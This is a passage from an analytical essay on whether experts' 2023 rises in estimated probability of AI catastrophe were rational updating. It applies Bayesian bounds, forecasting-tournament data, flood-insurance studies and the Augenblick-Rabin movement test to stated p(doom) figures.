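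Within about a year he had moved in the reader's direction. This doesn't prove the reader was right, because anyone with a much higher prior would have expected the same move. His diagnosis that 8% fell far short of the worry he would feel when facing such machines is better evidence. He had made the same mistake as in the GPT-6 example, and he discovered it before ChatGPT existed.

### The missing falls

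A bigger rise is harder to excuse. Take someone who had a credence of 2% in 2021 and 20% by the summer of 2023. By the 1/x bound, they should have thought in 2021 that they had at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 20%. Carlsmith applies the same limit to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that credence can allow at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. (Thorstad also doubts that estimating AI risk is a sensible exercise, which Carlsmith suspects is the deeper disagreement.)

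If a hundred people had started with an estimate of 2%, and each had received separate news, at most about ten should have reached 20%, and most of the others should have lowered their estimates. Public accounts from 2023 include few such decreases. One person, commenting on the essay *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, reported a slightly lower p(doom) after "seeing everyone else finally freaking out". Carlsmith had the impression that some other very worried people had also been slightly encouraged. But these changes were small and came from people who were already worried.

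Falls from a low figure are easy to miss, however, because they are small and newspapers don't report them. Suppose someone at 2% has a 5% chance of going to 20%. For the average to stay at 2%, they must fall to about 1.05% if they don't rise. Among many such people, about 19 would fall by less than one point for every one who rose by 18.

A better reply is that people were reacting to the same news. Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton "came to the same conclusion", and they were looking at the same products. If GPT-4 had been a flop, many people might have lowered their estimates together. The falls that balance the rise would then be ones that could have happened but didn't, so many people raising their estimates together is not much more suspicious than one person doing so.

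That reply works only if the news was improbable enough. Call the news E and the catastrophe H. Bayes' rule gives

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E) ≤ P(H) ÷ P(E)

because P(E | H) can't be more than 1. Someone who gave the news a 50% chance can at most double their credence when it arrives. To go from 2% to 20%, they must have given it a chance of 10% or less, and sharing the news with a thousand other people doesn't relax that limit.

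### How surprising the news was

Alexander notes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the 352 experts Katja Grace surveyed in 2016 did predict the AI revolution. She had asked them when AI would be able to do things such as fold laundry or write school essays. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, their forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall, but progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics and faster in language. For instance, they expected AI to write simple sorting programs by around 2026, and it did so in 2021.

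Forecasters did much worse on the years just before GPT-4. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. He asked them to predict the best AI scores in June 2022 on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They expected the best MATH score to rise from 7% to about 13% and thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely. It reached 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%.

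By mid-2022, it was possible to roughly foresee GPT-4's test scores. Steinhardt published forecasts that summer for the following one, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Both were close to what he expected, even though GPT-4 had set the MMLU record of 86.4%. Someone following these tests closely would have had their big surprise in June 2022, and GPT-4 should have added little to it. Yet most of the famous changes of mind came in spring 2023, after people had used the products, which suggests they were catching up on evidence that was already available.

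It could also mean that they learned something from the products that they hadn't learned from the tests. When Grace repeated her survey in mid-2022, the experts still thought AI would need years to write a high-school history essay or to beat an expert at answering factual questions that a web search could settle. Planned Obsolescence reports that both happened within months. The progress did surprise at least Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had expected to wait hundreds of years for anything even remotely like a human mind. He said it had caught him completely off guard.

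The best record of how improbable the progress seemed comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the average probabilities that superforecasters and AI experts assigned to the results AI later achieved. The last two columns use the limit just derived to show the largest factor by which each result alone could raise a coherent person's credence in a catastrophe.

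| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Most a superforecaster's credence could grow | Most an expert's credence could grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 11 times | 5 times |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 14 times | 4 times |
| Score on QuALITY, another AI benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% | 5 times | 2 times |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 43 times | 12 times |

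Not all of these results had happened by the end of 2023, so the table is only a rough guide to the surprises of that year. But it suggests that a tenfold rise would have been consistent with conservation of expected evidence for a typical superforecaster but not for a typical expert.

Even the superforecaster's credence could rise to its maximum only if P(E | H) were 1, which means that the catastrophe could not happen without this progress. That might be nearly true of a catastrophe before 2030, but it would be a strange thing to believe about one before 2100, because slow progress in the 2020s would still leave 70 years to build dangerous machines.

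Hinton's change of mind raises the same difficulty. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying, "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether AI will become more intelligent than people. He had thought it might take up to 50 years, but by 2023 he thought 5 to 20, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. The new range leaves less time to prepare, but both ranges end well before 2100, so the change can't on its own justify a huge rise in the estimated risk for the century.

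Hinton had other reasons, though. He had long believed that artificial neural networks were inferior to the brain, and the new models changed his mind. In a May 2023 talk that Bengio found persuasive, he also argued that digital minds would overtake human ones because computers can pass knowledge to one another vastly faster than people can by speaking. That argument did not depend on GPT-4. Carlsmith's 2021 report lists similar advantages of computers over brains and traces several of them to a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom.

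The experts' alarm was also news, and Carlsmith asks how improbable it was. Someone might put the risk below one in a thousand and say they will take it seriously once a paper about it appears in *Nature*. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above 0.1%. The same reasoning applies to anyone who was waiting for the experts to worry. Replying to his critic in 2021, Carlsmith could already cite one survey from 2008 and another published in 2017, both with estimates of around 5% for an AI catastrophe. But an outsider could reasonably have been surprised in 2023, when some of the most eminent people in the field became willing to express their worry in public and one of them left Google to do so.

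Predicting AI progress was a different task from predicting its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between how accurate the tournament's participants were in the short run and how high they estimated the long-term risks to be. A participant could have been badly wrong about MATH scores without being wrong about the chance of catastrophe.

Surprise is also becoming a weaker excuse. Epoch AI found that in a survey about 2025, the median forecasts for tests of AI research and development were mostly accurate. Half of these forecasters already expected human-level AI by 2030. If people like them become much more worried when a model arrives on schedule, Carlsmith's argument fully applies to them.

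### Whether the frightened self is the better judge

Carlsmith's argument also assumes that people judge better after seeing the new AI than before. His example of the nervous flyer is an exception, but Carlsmith usually trusts his later self.

One reason, in his view, is that some knowledge requires experience. He writes that a journalist may have the right number of casualties, but he trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty is. This seems right about how bad a catastrophe would be but is less convincing about how likely one is, since a soldier who has just seen a friend die is not obviously a better judge of who will win the war.

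Bengio gives a stronger reason to distrust the earlier, lower estimates. He writes that AI researchers want to believe their work does good and find it painful to suspect that it may do great harm, so they tend to dismiss the thought or look for reassuring arguments. He had himself accepted that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that its benefits would come long before its dangers, and that nobody could design safety measures for a machine of unknown type. None of these arguments is silly, but he had a motive to accept them without much scrutiny, which would have lowered his estimate of the risk for years.

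People can also get used to things too quickly. Carlsmith suspects that when a feared ability appears, it can seem harmless because ordinary life continues, and he still has the same apartment and the same back pain. So a gut reaction up close can be too weak as well as too strong. Carlsmith concludes that how far to trust it is a judgement call, and it is hard to say more without knowing the person.

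### Slow movement in one direction

Yudkowsky had complained about late updating much more rudely before ChatGPT came out. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, quotes him complaining about having to watch others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had taken six years earlier. He was criticizing users of Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, who had just brought forward their estimate of when an AI would pass a set of fairly general tests. They did so in response to Gato, a single system that could both use language and play games. He said his own beliefs, by contrast, could now follow "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect".

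Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought Metaculus forecasters should have updated sooner, because Gato only combined components that other researchers had already published. But David Johnston, one of the Metaculus forecasters, explained that he had always believed such a system was possible but had doubted that anyone would bother to build one. When somebody did, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. That was a reasonable response to news about what laboratories chose to do, though from outside it looked like a failure to extrapolate.

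Jotto999 mainly objects that Yudkowsky had no record of scored forecasts to support the boast, and compares him to a pundit who always warns of a recession and takes credit whenever the market falls. Such credit can be misleading. Suppose a crowd gives 90% to each of ten events and nine of them happen. A rival who gave 99% to all ten will see the crowd move toward their forecast nine times, but the rival is still the worse forecaster, with an average squared error of 0.098 compared with the crowd's 0.090.

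*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* defends slow, one-way movement more directly. Its example is a person who thinks that either somebody will find a way to make AI safe or there will be a catastrophe. To add some numbers, suppose they give a solution a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, equally likely in each year. Their credence in a catastrophe starts at 50%. If no solution turns up, it rises to 53% after one year, 67% after five and 91% after nine. If a solution does turn up, it drops to zero. The person can therefore reason correctly and still raise their estimate every year until a solution is found.

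This defence also has a limit. If a credence rises only because reassuring news has not arrived, it grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − q), where q is the chance that the news would have arrived by now. One commenter on the essay had given a 30% chance to language models ceasing to improve with scale. If that would have removed the risk entirely, seeing the improvement continue could raise this person's estimate from 2% to 2.9%. To reach 20% this way, they would need to have been 90% sure of being reassured by 2023. Few people who expected human-level AI to be decades away can have believed that the question would be settled so soon.

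Another commenter points out that a steady trend may mean estimates have moved too far, if people count the same facts again each time somebody new finds them persuasive. In that case, the right response is to move part of the way back. Jumping to where the trend seems to lead would make the error worse.

### How the two errors combine

The same person can underreact before 2023 and overreact during it, and both errors make the rise in their estimate larger. Suppose the evidence supported a credence of 6% in 2021 and 12% in 2023, but somebody went from 2% to 20%. Of the 18-point rise, six points were justified by the new evidence, four corrected the earlier underreaction and eight were overreaction. Carlsmith's argument can show that 2% and 20% are inconsistent, given how likely the person thought the news was, but it can't show how much of the rise belongs to each of these three parts.

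The case for underreaction is strongest for people who had long expected AI to become very capable and still gave a low estimate of the risk, as Carlsmith did. Bengio's account suggests that many other researchers had avoided thinking about the risk, although much of his surprise at ChatGPT was real. So some of the 2023 rise was probably overdue. But people who react late to a danger can still overreact, and the size of the rise alone can't rule that out.

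## What later stability, rise or decay would each show

If people overreacted in 2023, their estimates should have fallen once they noticed. If they reacted by the right amount, nobody could have predicted whether their estimates would next rise or fall on average. People who reacted late may have moved only part of the way, so that their estimates still had further to rise. Or they may have caught up completely, after which their estimates should have behaved like those of people who were never late. A later estimate can therefore suggest that the 2023 estimate was too high or too low, but it can't show whether a sound 2023 estimate was overdue. To judge that, one has to look at the estimate from before 2023, as Carlsmith did with his own 5%.

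### Falling figures

Overreaction in 2023 would produce a later fall in estimates, but people whose 2023 estimates were right may also have lowered them after good news, such as a safety method working or AI progress stalling.

Estimates may also fall because less time remains for a catastrophe to happen. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) imagines someone who sees a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe every year and thinks it will come by 2050 or never. That person's credence falls slowly, from about 24% at the start of 2023 to 21% after three uneventful years. But if the person sees a 2% chance every year and thinks the danger will last only ten years, three uneventful years lower their credence from 18% to 13%, which looks a lot like becoming less worried. The effect also depends on how the question is worded. A probability of catastrophe by 2050 should shrink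 as 2050 approaches, other things being equal, but a probability of catastrophe within the next ten years needn't, because it covers a new decade each time somebody asks.

Even without a deadline, a sound estimate below 50% will often fall. Suppose someone at 20% expects news that has an 80% chance of being mildly reassuring, which would take them to 15%, and a 20% chance of being alarming, which would take them to 40%. The average is still 20%. Four times out of five, though, an onlooker will see the figure drop by a quarter and may conclude that the person had panicked. If many people each received separate news like this, the onlooker could average their figures and get 20% back. If they all heard the same news (a common shock), they would probably all drop to 15%, and so would the average.

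A later fall in estimates can also be the mistake. People get used to things, as Carlsmith noticed in himself, and they may become less alarmed without having learned anything new.

### Flood insurance

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, measured how alarm fades by counting how many Americans bought flood insurance before and after large floods. The federal government sets the price and doesn't raise it for a town in response to a recent flood, so a change in purchases is a rough sign of a change in how likely people think another flood is.

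In the year of a flood, flood insurance policies per person in the affected towns rose by 8%. They were 9% above their old level a year later and then declined, until after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. When a town flooded again, the same jump and decline followed. The American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016), which uses Gallagher's longer run of data, says take-up returns to normal after about 15 years.

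Most of these places had decades of flood records, so one more flood should not have changed people's estimates much. Gallagher compared two models of how they might have learned. In the model with full memory, a homeowner's estimate of the yearly chance of a flood is roughly the number of past floods divided by the number of years on record. Five floods in 50 years give an estimate of 10%. A sixth flood in year 51 raises it to 11.8%, and nine dry years bring it back to 10%. In the model with forgetting, older years count for less. If each year on record loses a tenth of its weight annually, the whole record counts as only about ten years of data, and a flood raises the estimate from 10% to 19%. Six dry years then bring it back to about 10%.

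Gallagher found that full memory couldn't explain both the size of the jump in purchases and the speed of the decline, and that forgetting explained them better. He also found that people in towns that hadn't flooded, but that shared a local television market with one that had, raised their purchases by about a third as much. The distance to the flood made no difference, nor did whether the flooded county had a similar history of floods. This is hard to explain as careful learning about one's own risk, and it seems to be the best evidence that vividness caused some of the increase.

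Gallagher reports that most researchers think Americans buy too little flood insurance in ordinary years, and that some describe the whole pattern as an underreaction before the flood, though he allows that a few people may buy too much just afterwards. If most researchers are right, many homeowners were closer to the truth when they were frightened than a decade later, so the later drop in coverage need not mean that they had panicked and then come to their senses. The same could be true of an AI researcher whose estimate sank back to its 2021 level. The drop would show that the alarm wore off, but not whether it had been excessive.

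Some of the 2023 rise in AI risk estimates may not have reflected alarm. According to Resources' *Buying Flood Insurance after the Hurricane*, flood insurance purchases rise by a little more than 7% after a hurricane, and the effect is gone within three years. But households in high-risk areas have to buy flood insurance if they accept federal disaster aid, and voluntary purchases rise by only 1.5%. Similarly, some people may have stated a high probability in 2023 because their colleagues were doing so.

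Newcomers may also cause a decline. After a flood, insurance purchases fell back faster in growing towns than in shrinking ones, perhaps because the new residents had not experienced the flood. The average in a survey of AI researchers could fall in the same way, as people who weren't following the field in 2023 join it. The evidence is mixed even for floods, since Gallagher found no significant difference between counties with many new arrivals and counties with few.

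The flood analogy fails in part because nobody can assume that the danger from AI has stayed the same since 2023. Gallagher assumes that each community's chance of flooding stayed the same from 1958 to 2007, and engineers largely agree, so a spike that fades must come from a change in people rather than in the risk. A flood is also the event people insure against, whereas GPT-4 was at most a warning sign. People usually have some dry years after a flood in which to forget it, but AI companies kept releasing new models. Gallagher could also average over 11,025 cases of a county flooding, whereas the spring of 2023 is a single case.

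### Rising figures

Someone who caught up only partway in 2023 should have gone on raising their estimate. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, tested whether people usually change their forecasts by too little. They studied 515 volunteers who forecast world events in a tournament between 2011 and 2015, and recalculated each person's forecasts as if every change had been somewhat larger or smaller. For 65% of the volunteers, larger changes would have made the last forecast on a question more accurate, while 25% would have done better with smaller ones.

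Underreaction was therefore common but slight. The median volunteer needed changes only 10% larger. If someone who went from 5% to 20% in 2023 had fallen short by that much, the right figure would have been 21.5%. People may fall much further short on AI catastrophe, where no question closes and nobody receives a score. But the same study also gives a reason for caution about calling people slow to update, because the volunteers moved too much on average by a measure that compares how much forecasts moved with how uncertain they were at the start. Perhaps they moved back and forth on minor news and still stopped short of the right answer.

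A rise in risk estimates can be a reasonable response to bad news. If a dangerous ability appears sooner than expected, a good forecaster will raise their estimate, but an outsider who sees only the estimates will think the forecaster was slow to update. A person's estimate can also rise, up to a limit, just because AI progress hasn't stalled, since a stall would have been reassuring.

Forecasters can even be surprised in the same direction year after year without being slow to update. Professional forecasts of interest rates and economic growth have long looked irrational, because their errors are biased and can be partly predicted from the forecasters' latest revisions. *Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) shows that perfectly Bayesian forecasters could make such errors if they had to learn how the economy worked from data that revealed it slowly.

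A made-up example shows how this might happen with AI. Suppose forecasters expect AI to improve by 10 points a year on some scale, and they give that expectation as much weight as four years of data. The real pace turns out to be 20. After one year they should expect (4 × 10 + 20) ÷ 5, or 12 points a year. After three years they should expect 14.3, and after six years 16. Their forecast is too low every year, so they keep raising it, and if their estimate of the danger depends on the pace, it rises every year too. The pattern is obvious in hindsight, but they couldn't have corrected for it in advance, because for all they knew the pace could equally well have been zero. Because everybody is watching the same technology, a hundred forecasters would make the same run of errors together.

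This excuse works only for people who were unsure how fast AI would improve. Someone who had always expected AI to improve by 20 points a year, and who became more worried each time it did, would be making the same mistake that Carlsmith found in himself.

### Figures that stay the same

Stable estimates after 2023 would best support the view that the rise was a fitting response, but they would also result if people never thought about the question again. Carlsmith complains of worried people who would accept early evidence that they were right but, if none came, would remain "just as confident". He suspects that the main barriers to changing one's mind are social, such as embarrassment, loyalty to a group and concern for status. A person whose p(doom) has appeared in the newspapers faces more of these barriers than an anonymous survey respondent.

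In the forecasting tournament, an average of 19% of a volunteer's forecasts re-entered their previous figure. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who did this often were slightly less accurate. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), the predicted score was 0.35 for someone who almost never repeated a figure and 0.37 for someone who did so 37% of the time. The difference didn't show up reliably among superforecasters. Repeating an estimate is therefore only weak evidence against its accuracy.

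Volunteers in the tournament who made large changes to their forecasts tended to be less accurate, but mostly because they had started from bad estimates. By the last forecast on each question, the accuracy gap between them and the volunteers who made small changes was only about a third of its initial size. If AI risk estimates behave similarly, a big jump in 2023 followed by stability should cast more doubt on the old figure than on the new one.

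### A worked example

Suppose one person's estimate rose from 5% to 20% in 2023. In this example, the evidence warranted only 10% if they overreacted, 20% if they got it right, and 30% if they were late and still hadn't caught up. By 2026 they have corrected any mistake, but three years of news have also moved their estimate. Suppose the news spreads such people's later estimates around the corrected figure in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two thirds of them end up within 10 points of it.

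Their 2026 figure is 20%. That is at the centre of the curve for a fitting response and 10 points from the centre of the curve for each of the other two readings. A bell curve's height at distance d from its centre is proportional to exp(−d² ÷ 2s²), where s is the standard deviation, here 10 points. At 10 points from the centre, the height is therefore exp(−0.5), or about 61%, of the peak height. This makes a figure of 20% about 1.65 times as likely if the response was fitting as it is under either of the other readings. Someone who gave the three readings equal credence beforehand should now have the credences in the second row below.

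| Figure in 2026 | Overreacted | Response was fitting | Late and still too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 20% | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| 30% | 8% | 35% | 57% |

If the person's estimate stays perfectly flat, the probability that their 2023 response was fitting rises from 33% to 45%, so it is still more likely than not that they got it wrong. Even if their estimate halves, there is a 35% chance that it was right in 2023 and that good news has arrived since. Later estimates are better at distinguishing overreaction from being late. If the later estimate is 10%, overreaction is about seven times as likely as being late.

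The ratio of 1.65 depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Case in which the later figure, or the average of several, is 20% | How strongly it favours a fitting response over either rival |
|---|---|
| One person, scatter of 10 points | 1.65 to 1 |
| One person, scatter of 5 points | 7.4 to 1 |
| One person, scatter of 20 points | 1.13 to 1 |
| One person, scatter of 10 points, only half of any error corrected | 1.13 to 1 |
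| Five people with independent news, scatter of 10 points | 12 to 1 |
| Ten people with independent news, scatter of 10 points | 148 to 1 |
| Ten people, half of the variance due to common shocks | 2.5 to 1 |

If each person received independent news, each extra person would multiply the ratio by another 1.65, and ten people would nearly settle the matter, assuming that either all ten made the same kind of error or none made one. But AI researchers read about the same models and accidents. If common shocks account for half of the variance in each person's figure, averaging can remove only the other half, and the ratio can never exceed 2.7 to 1, however many people take part. The test would then need good information about what the news since 2023 warranted, rather than more respondents.

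The bell curve also oversimplifies. For someone whose evidence warrants 10%, it puts about one estimate in six below zero. The person who expected to move to either 15% or 40% also had a standard deviation of 10 points, but a sound estimate of 20% was certain to change in their case.

### How much a live estimate should move

Whether 10 points is a reasonable amount of scatter depends on how quickly evidence about AI comes in. Thomas Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, argues that people should change their estimates far more often than most of them seem to. His argument uses a property of martingales: the variance of the whole journey is the sum of the variances of the steps. If the truth eventually comes out, a credence that starts at p must finish at 0 or 1, and the variance of the finishing point is p(1 − p). A step of one percentage point up or down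 has a variance of 0.01², or 0.0001. So the expected number of steps is

p(1 − p) ÷ 0.0001

A person at 50% should expect 2,500 one-point steps. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five steps a week. A person at 20% should expect 1,600 steps, and one at 1% should expect 99.

Kwa doesn't think real estimates should move quite that often, because some news is much bigger than the rest. But he compares them to the stock market, where weekly moves of 1% are routine and moves of 10% happen only a couple of times a decade. He guesses that an ideal market price for AI doom would move by a point in perhaps half of weeks.

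A commenter named Lawrence replied that the result depends on the evidence coming in small pieces. If the steps were 10 points each, a person at 50% would need only 25. Averages can also mislead, since a person at 1% who moves in one-point steps has a 50% chance of reaching zero on the first step. In Lawrence's most extreme example, a person at 50% thinks that doom could come without warning at any moment in the next ten years, after which the danger will be over. Their credence should fall by about a tenth of a point in a typical week, and its only large change would be a jump to 100% if the catastrophe begins.

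The two later agreed on most of this. They accepted that frequent small changes are consistent with rational belief under many reasonable assumptions, and that the example with no warning almost never describes a sufficiently smart forecaster. Lawrence remained unsure whether most people learn enough about AI in a week to justify a change. Neither recommends trying to change estimates more often, because fixating on individual news stories is a bad way to forecast.

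They also cite superforecasters, who they say make lots of little updates. The tournament data only partly support this. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question, compared with two for other volunteers, and their changes were smaller. But the average change was still 11 points, on questions that typically stayed open for about three months. Atanasov and colleagues add that their results may not apply to fields where evidence comes in a few large steps, such as drug trials. AI research could well be such a field, if most of what people learn comes from a few major releases.

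The same arithmetic limits how much a person's estimate should fluctuate. One reader of Kwa's argument admitted to moving by 5 points every one to three weeks. Starting from 50% with ten years to go, that person should expect at most about 100 such changes, or ten a year, so they were changing their estimate too often. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay works out a similar limit for someone who swings between 20% and 30%. At 20%, they should give a rise to 30% a chance of at most 2/3, because 20% is two thirds of 30%. At 30%, they should give a fall to 20% a chance of at most 7/8, because it would raise their credence in survival from 70% to 80%. The chance of ten full swings is therefore no more than (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about half a percent. A person who swings like this could still give the same figure in 2023 and 2026, so asking them only in those two years would not reveal the swings.

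Kwa's rule can also be used to calculate the scatter in the worked example. For a person at 20%, the total variance of future changes is 0.16. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, their figure should scatter by about 22 points over three years. If it arrives evenly until 2100, the three-year scatter is about 8 points. The example's 10 points assume that the evidence arrives evenly over 48 years. For people who expect a decision about humanity's future within a decade, the example therefore assumed too little scatter, and a single later figure should count for even less than it did there.

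With 10 points of scatter, a person who is still paying attention has about an 8% chance of being within one point of their old figure after three years. If most of a group repeated their 2023 numbers exactly, we could reasonably suspect that they had stopped updating. Rounding weakens this suspicion, because someone who rounds to the nearest 10% has a 38% chance of saying 20% again.

Lawrence's example makes repeating the same figure easier to excuse, but only when the deadline is distant. Suppose someone at 20% in 2023 expected no warning before a catastrophe and thought it could come at any time until 2100. Three years without a catastrophe should have lowered their estimate to 19.4%, which they could still reasonably report as 20%. If they thought the danger would end in 2033, it should have fallen to 15%.

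## Statistical tests on a series of stated probabilities

Kwa's rule for how often to change an estimate assumes that the answer eventually becomes known. The question of AI catastrophe will not be settled soon, so testing the figures from 2022 onward requires a rule that also works for a series that stops before the answer is known. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) provide one in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*.

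Augenblick and Rabin compare two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence p. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in p(1 − p) between the first credence and the last. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, it measures how unsure a person is of the answer. They prove that a Bayesian's expected movement equals their expected uncertainty reduction over any stretch of time. Someone who keeps changing their mind should therefore be learning something and, on average, becoming surer.

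### The derivation

Take a single change, from p to q. The movement is (q − p)² and the uncertainty reduction is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first gives the excess movement:

(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

= 2p² − 2pq − p + q

= (2p − 1)(p − q)

Before the news arrives, the person knows p but not q. The martingale property makes q equal p on average, so p − q averages zero. Multiplying p − q by the known number 2p − 1 keeps the average at zero. The excess for a longer series is the sum of its steps' excesses, so it averages zero too.

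Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wonders whether both will be heads.

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 | 3/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 | 3/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 | 3/16 |

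The four outcomes are equally likely, so the movement averages (5 + 5 + 1 + 1) ÷ 64, or 3/16. The one-step formula gives the same result. The excess is (0.5 − 1)(0.25 − 0.50), or 1/8, if the first toss is heads, and −1/8 if it is tails. The second toss adds no excess, because it either starts from 50%, where 2p − 1 is zero, or leaves the credence at 0%.

A person who sees heads first has an excess of 1/8 without making any mistake, so only an average over many changes can be evidence against somebody's reasoning.

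### What an excess usually indicates

To show how errors affect the result, Augenblick and Rabin consider a person with a credence of 20% in a claim who is about to receive one piece of evidence. The evidence has an 80% chance of pointing the right way, whether the claim is true or false. The person therefore has a 32% chance of seeing evidence for the claim and a 68% chance of seeing evidence against it. The table gives the credences the person would reach under Bayes' rule and under four common errors, and the averages those credences imply.

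| How the person updates | After evidence for | After evidence against | Average | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule | 50% | 5.9% | 20% | 0 |
| Overreacts, treating 4-to-1 evidence as 16 to 1 | 80% | 1.5% | 26.6% | 0.040 |
| Underreacts, treating it as 2 to 1 | 33% | 11.1% | 18.2% | −0.011 |
| Partly forgets the prior, starting from 33% | 67% | 11.1% | 28.9% | 0.053 |
| Exaggerates the prior, starting from 5.9% | 20% | 1.5% | 7.4% | −0.075 |

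The person who overreacts does so in both directions, but at 20% they have more room to rise than to fall, so their estimate rises by 6.6 points on average. A group that began 2023 with low estimates would therefore tend to drift upward even if it overreacted equally to alarming and reassuring news.

In this example, overreaction and forgetting the prior both produce an excess, while underreaction and exaggerating the prior both produce a deficit, so the sign doesn't distinguish between the two errors in each pair.

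### Three figures from one person

Suppose somebody put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% in 2021, 20% in 2023 and 15% in 2026. Their movement is

0.18² + 0.05² = 0.0349

Their uncertainty reduction is

0.02 × 0.98 − 0.15 × 0.85 = −0.1079

The reduction in uncertainty is negative because a person at 15% is less sure than a person at 2%. The excess is therefore 0.0349 − (−0.1079) = 0.1428. By the one-step formula, the rise contributes 0.1728 and the fall contributes −0.03.

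Below 50%, 2p − 1 is negative, so every rise produces an excess and every fall a deficit. Almost everyone whose estimate rose in 2023 started below 50%, so they have an excess for that year whether they panicked, responded sensibly or caught up late. We therefore learn little from the statistic beyond the fact that their estimates went up.

The test is more misleading for the years after 2023. If the person had overreacted and was now correcting the mistake, their fall from 20% to 15% would produce a deficit, which researchers usually associate with underreaction. If they had been late to update and rose further to 30%, that step would produce an excess of 0.06, which looks like overreaction. The test gives the wrong label in both cases because it detects a tendency to return towards 50%. It works well on people who become too certain and then move back. Someone who overreacts by going from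 2% to 20% has become less certain, and correcting the mistake moves them away from 50%.

The test also can't detect any error in a change that starts at exactly 50%, and it gives little weight to changes that start nearby. A fall from Christiano's 46% to 26% would contribute −0.016, whereas a fall of the same size from 30% to 10% would contribute −0.08.

The movement test also can't detect a failure to consider evidence. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who ignores a piece of news but otherwise updates properly has the same series of credences as a Bayesian who never received it. They see this as partly an advantage, since a reasonable person can miss something, "but maybe not glaring evidence". If Bengio ignored evidence in 2019 but otherwise updated properly, the test would not detect his mistake, although the lateness of his reaction is one of the main things in dispute.

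### How much data the test needs

If the truth eventually comes out, a credence that starts at 50% should have an average movement of 0.25. Movement can't be negative, so it can reach 5 at most 5% of the time without pushing the average above 0.25. By also limiting how much the movement can vary, Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.69. They report that a more complicated proof brings it down to 2.065 and that the true value is probably about 1.31. An unfinished series can't have moved more than the finished series it is part of, so the same cutoffs are safe for it.

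Going above 2.69 takes a lot of mind-changing. Someone who swung between 50% and 30% would need 68 changes.

The cutoff is lower for people who start from a lower probability. From 10% it is 1.64, and from 2% the simplest version of the argument gives 0.0196 ÷ 0.05, or about 0.39. The series of 2%, 20% and 15% has less than a tenth of that movement, so the movement rule shows only that a coherent person had at most a 56% chance of moving so much. The 1/x bound is far stricter here, at 10%. For Hendrycks's reported move from 20% to 80%, the movement rule gives 44% and the 1/x bound gives 25%. The 1/x bound, which is older and simpler, is therefore better for one big jump. The movement rule is more useful for testing people who make many moderate changes, none of them remarkable in itself.

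No single series can show that someone updated too little. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before the election. If he never makes one, an observer's credence in his victory rises from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, and the sum of the squared steps is almost zero. An AI researcher whose estimate hardly changes from year to year can always claim to be in a similar position.

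Pooling many series makes the test much more powerful. The researcher calculates the excess for every change in the data, takes the average and checks whether it differs from zero by more than chance would explain. This assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which fails if the changes are too few or too small. Augenblick and Rabin simulated more than 300,000 mixtures of possible changes and arrived at a rule of thumb that the total movement should be at least 3. With that much movement, a test designed to wrongly flag Bayesians 5% of the time did so less than 10% of the time in 97% of the mixtures. They acknowledge that the choice of 3 is somewhat arbitrary.

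If each person's series has a movement of 0.0349, as in the example, it takes 86 people to reach a total of 3. Carlsmith's revision from 5% to 10% has a movement of only 0.0025, so it would take 1,200 people with revisions like his. Even these counts hold only if the series are independent, which is hard to believe of people who follow the same AI models.

### Noise in the stated figures

Stated probabilities are imperfect measures of credences. If the errors average zero, have variance σ², and are unrelated to the credences and to each other, they add 2σ² to the expected square of each change, because there is an error at both ends. They also lower the measured p(1 − p) on average, but by the same amount at both ends, so the expected difference between the ends stays the same. Noise therefore adds 2σ² to the expected excess of every change.

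Errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points add 0.005 to the expected excess per change. Someone whose credence stayed at 20%, and who gave ten figures with errors of this size, would build up an expected excess of 0.045 over the nine changes. This equals the excess from Carlsmith's revision from 5% to 10%.

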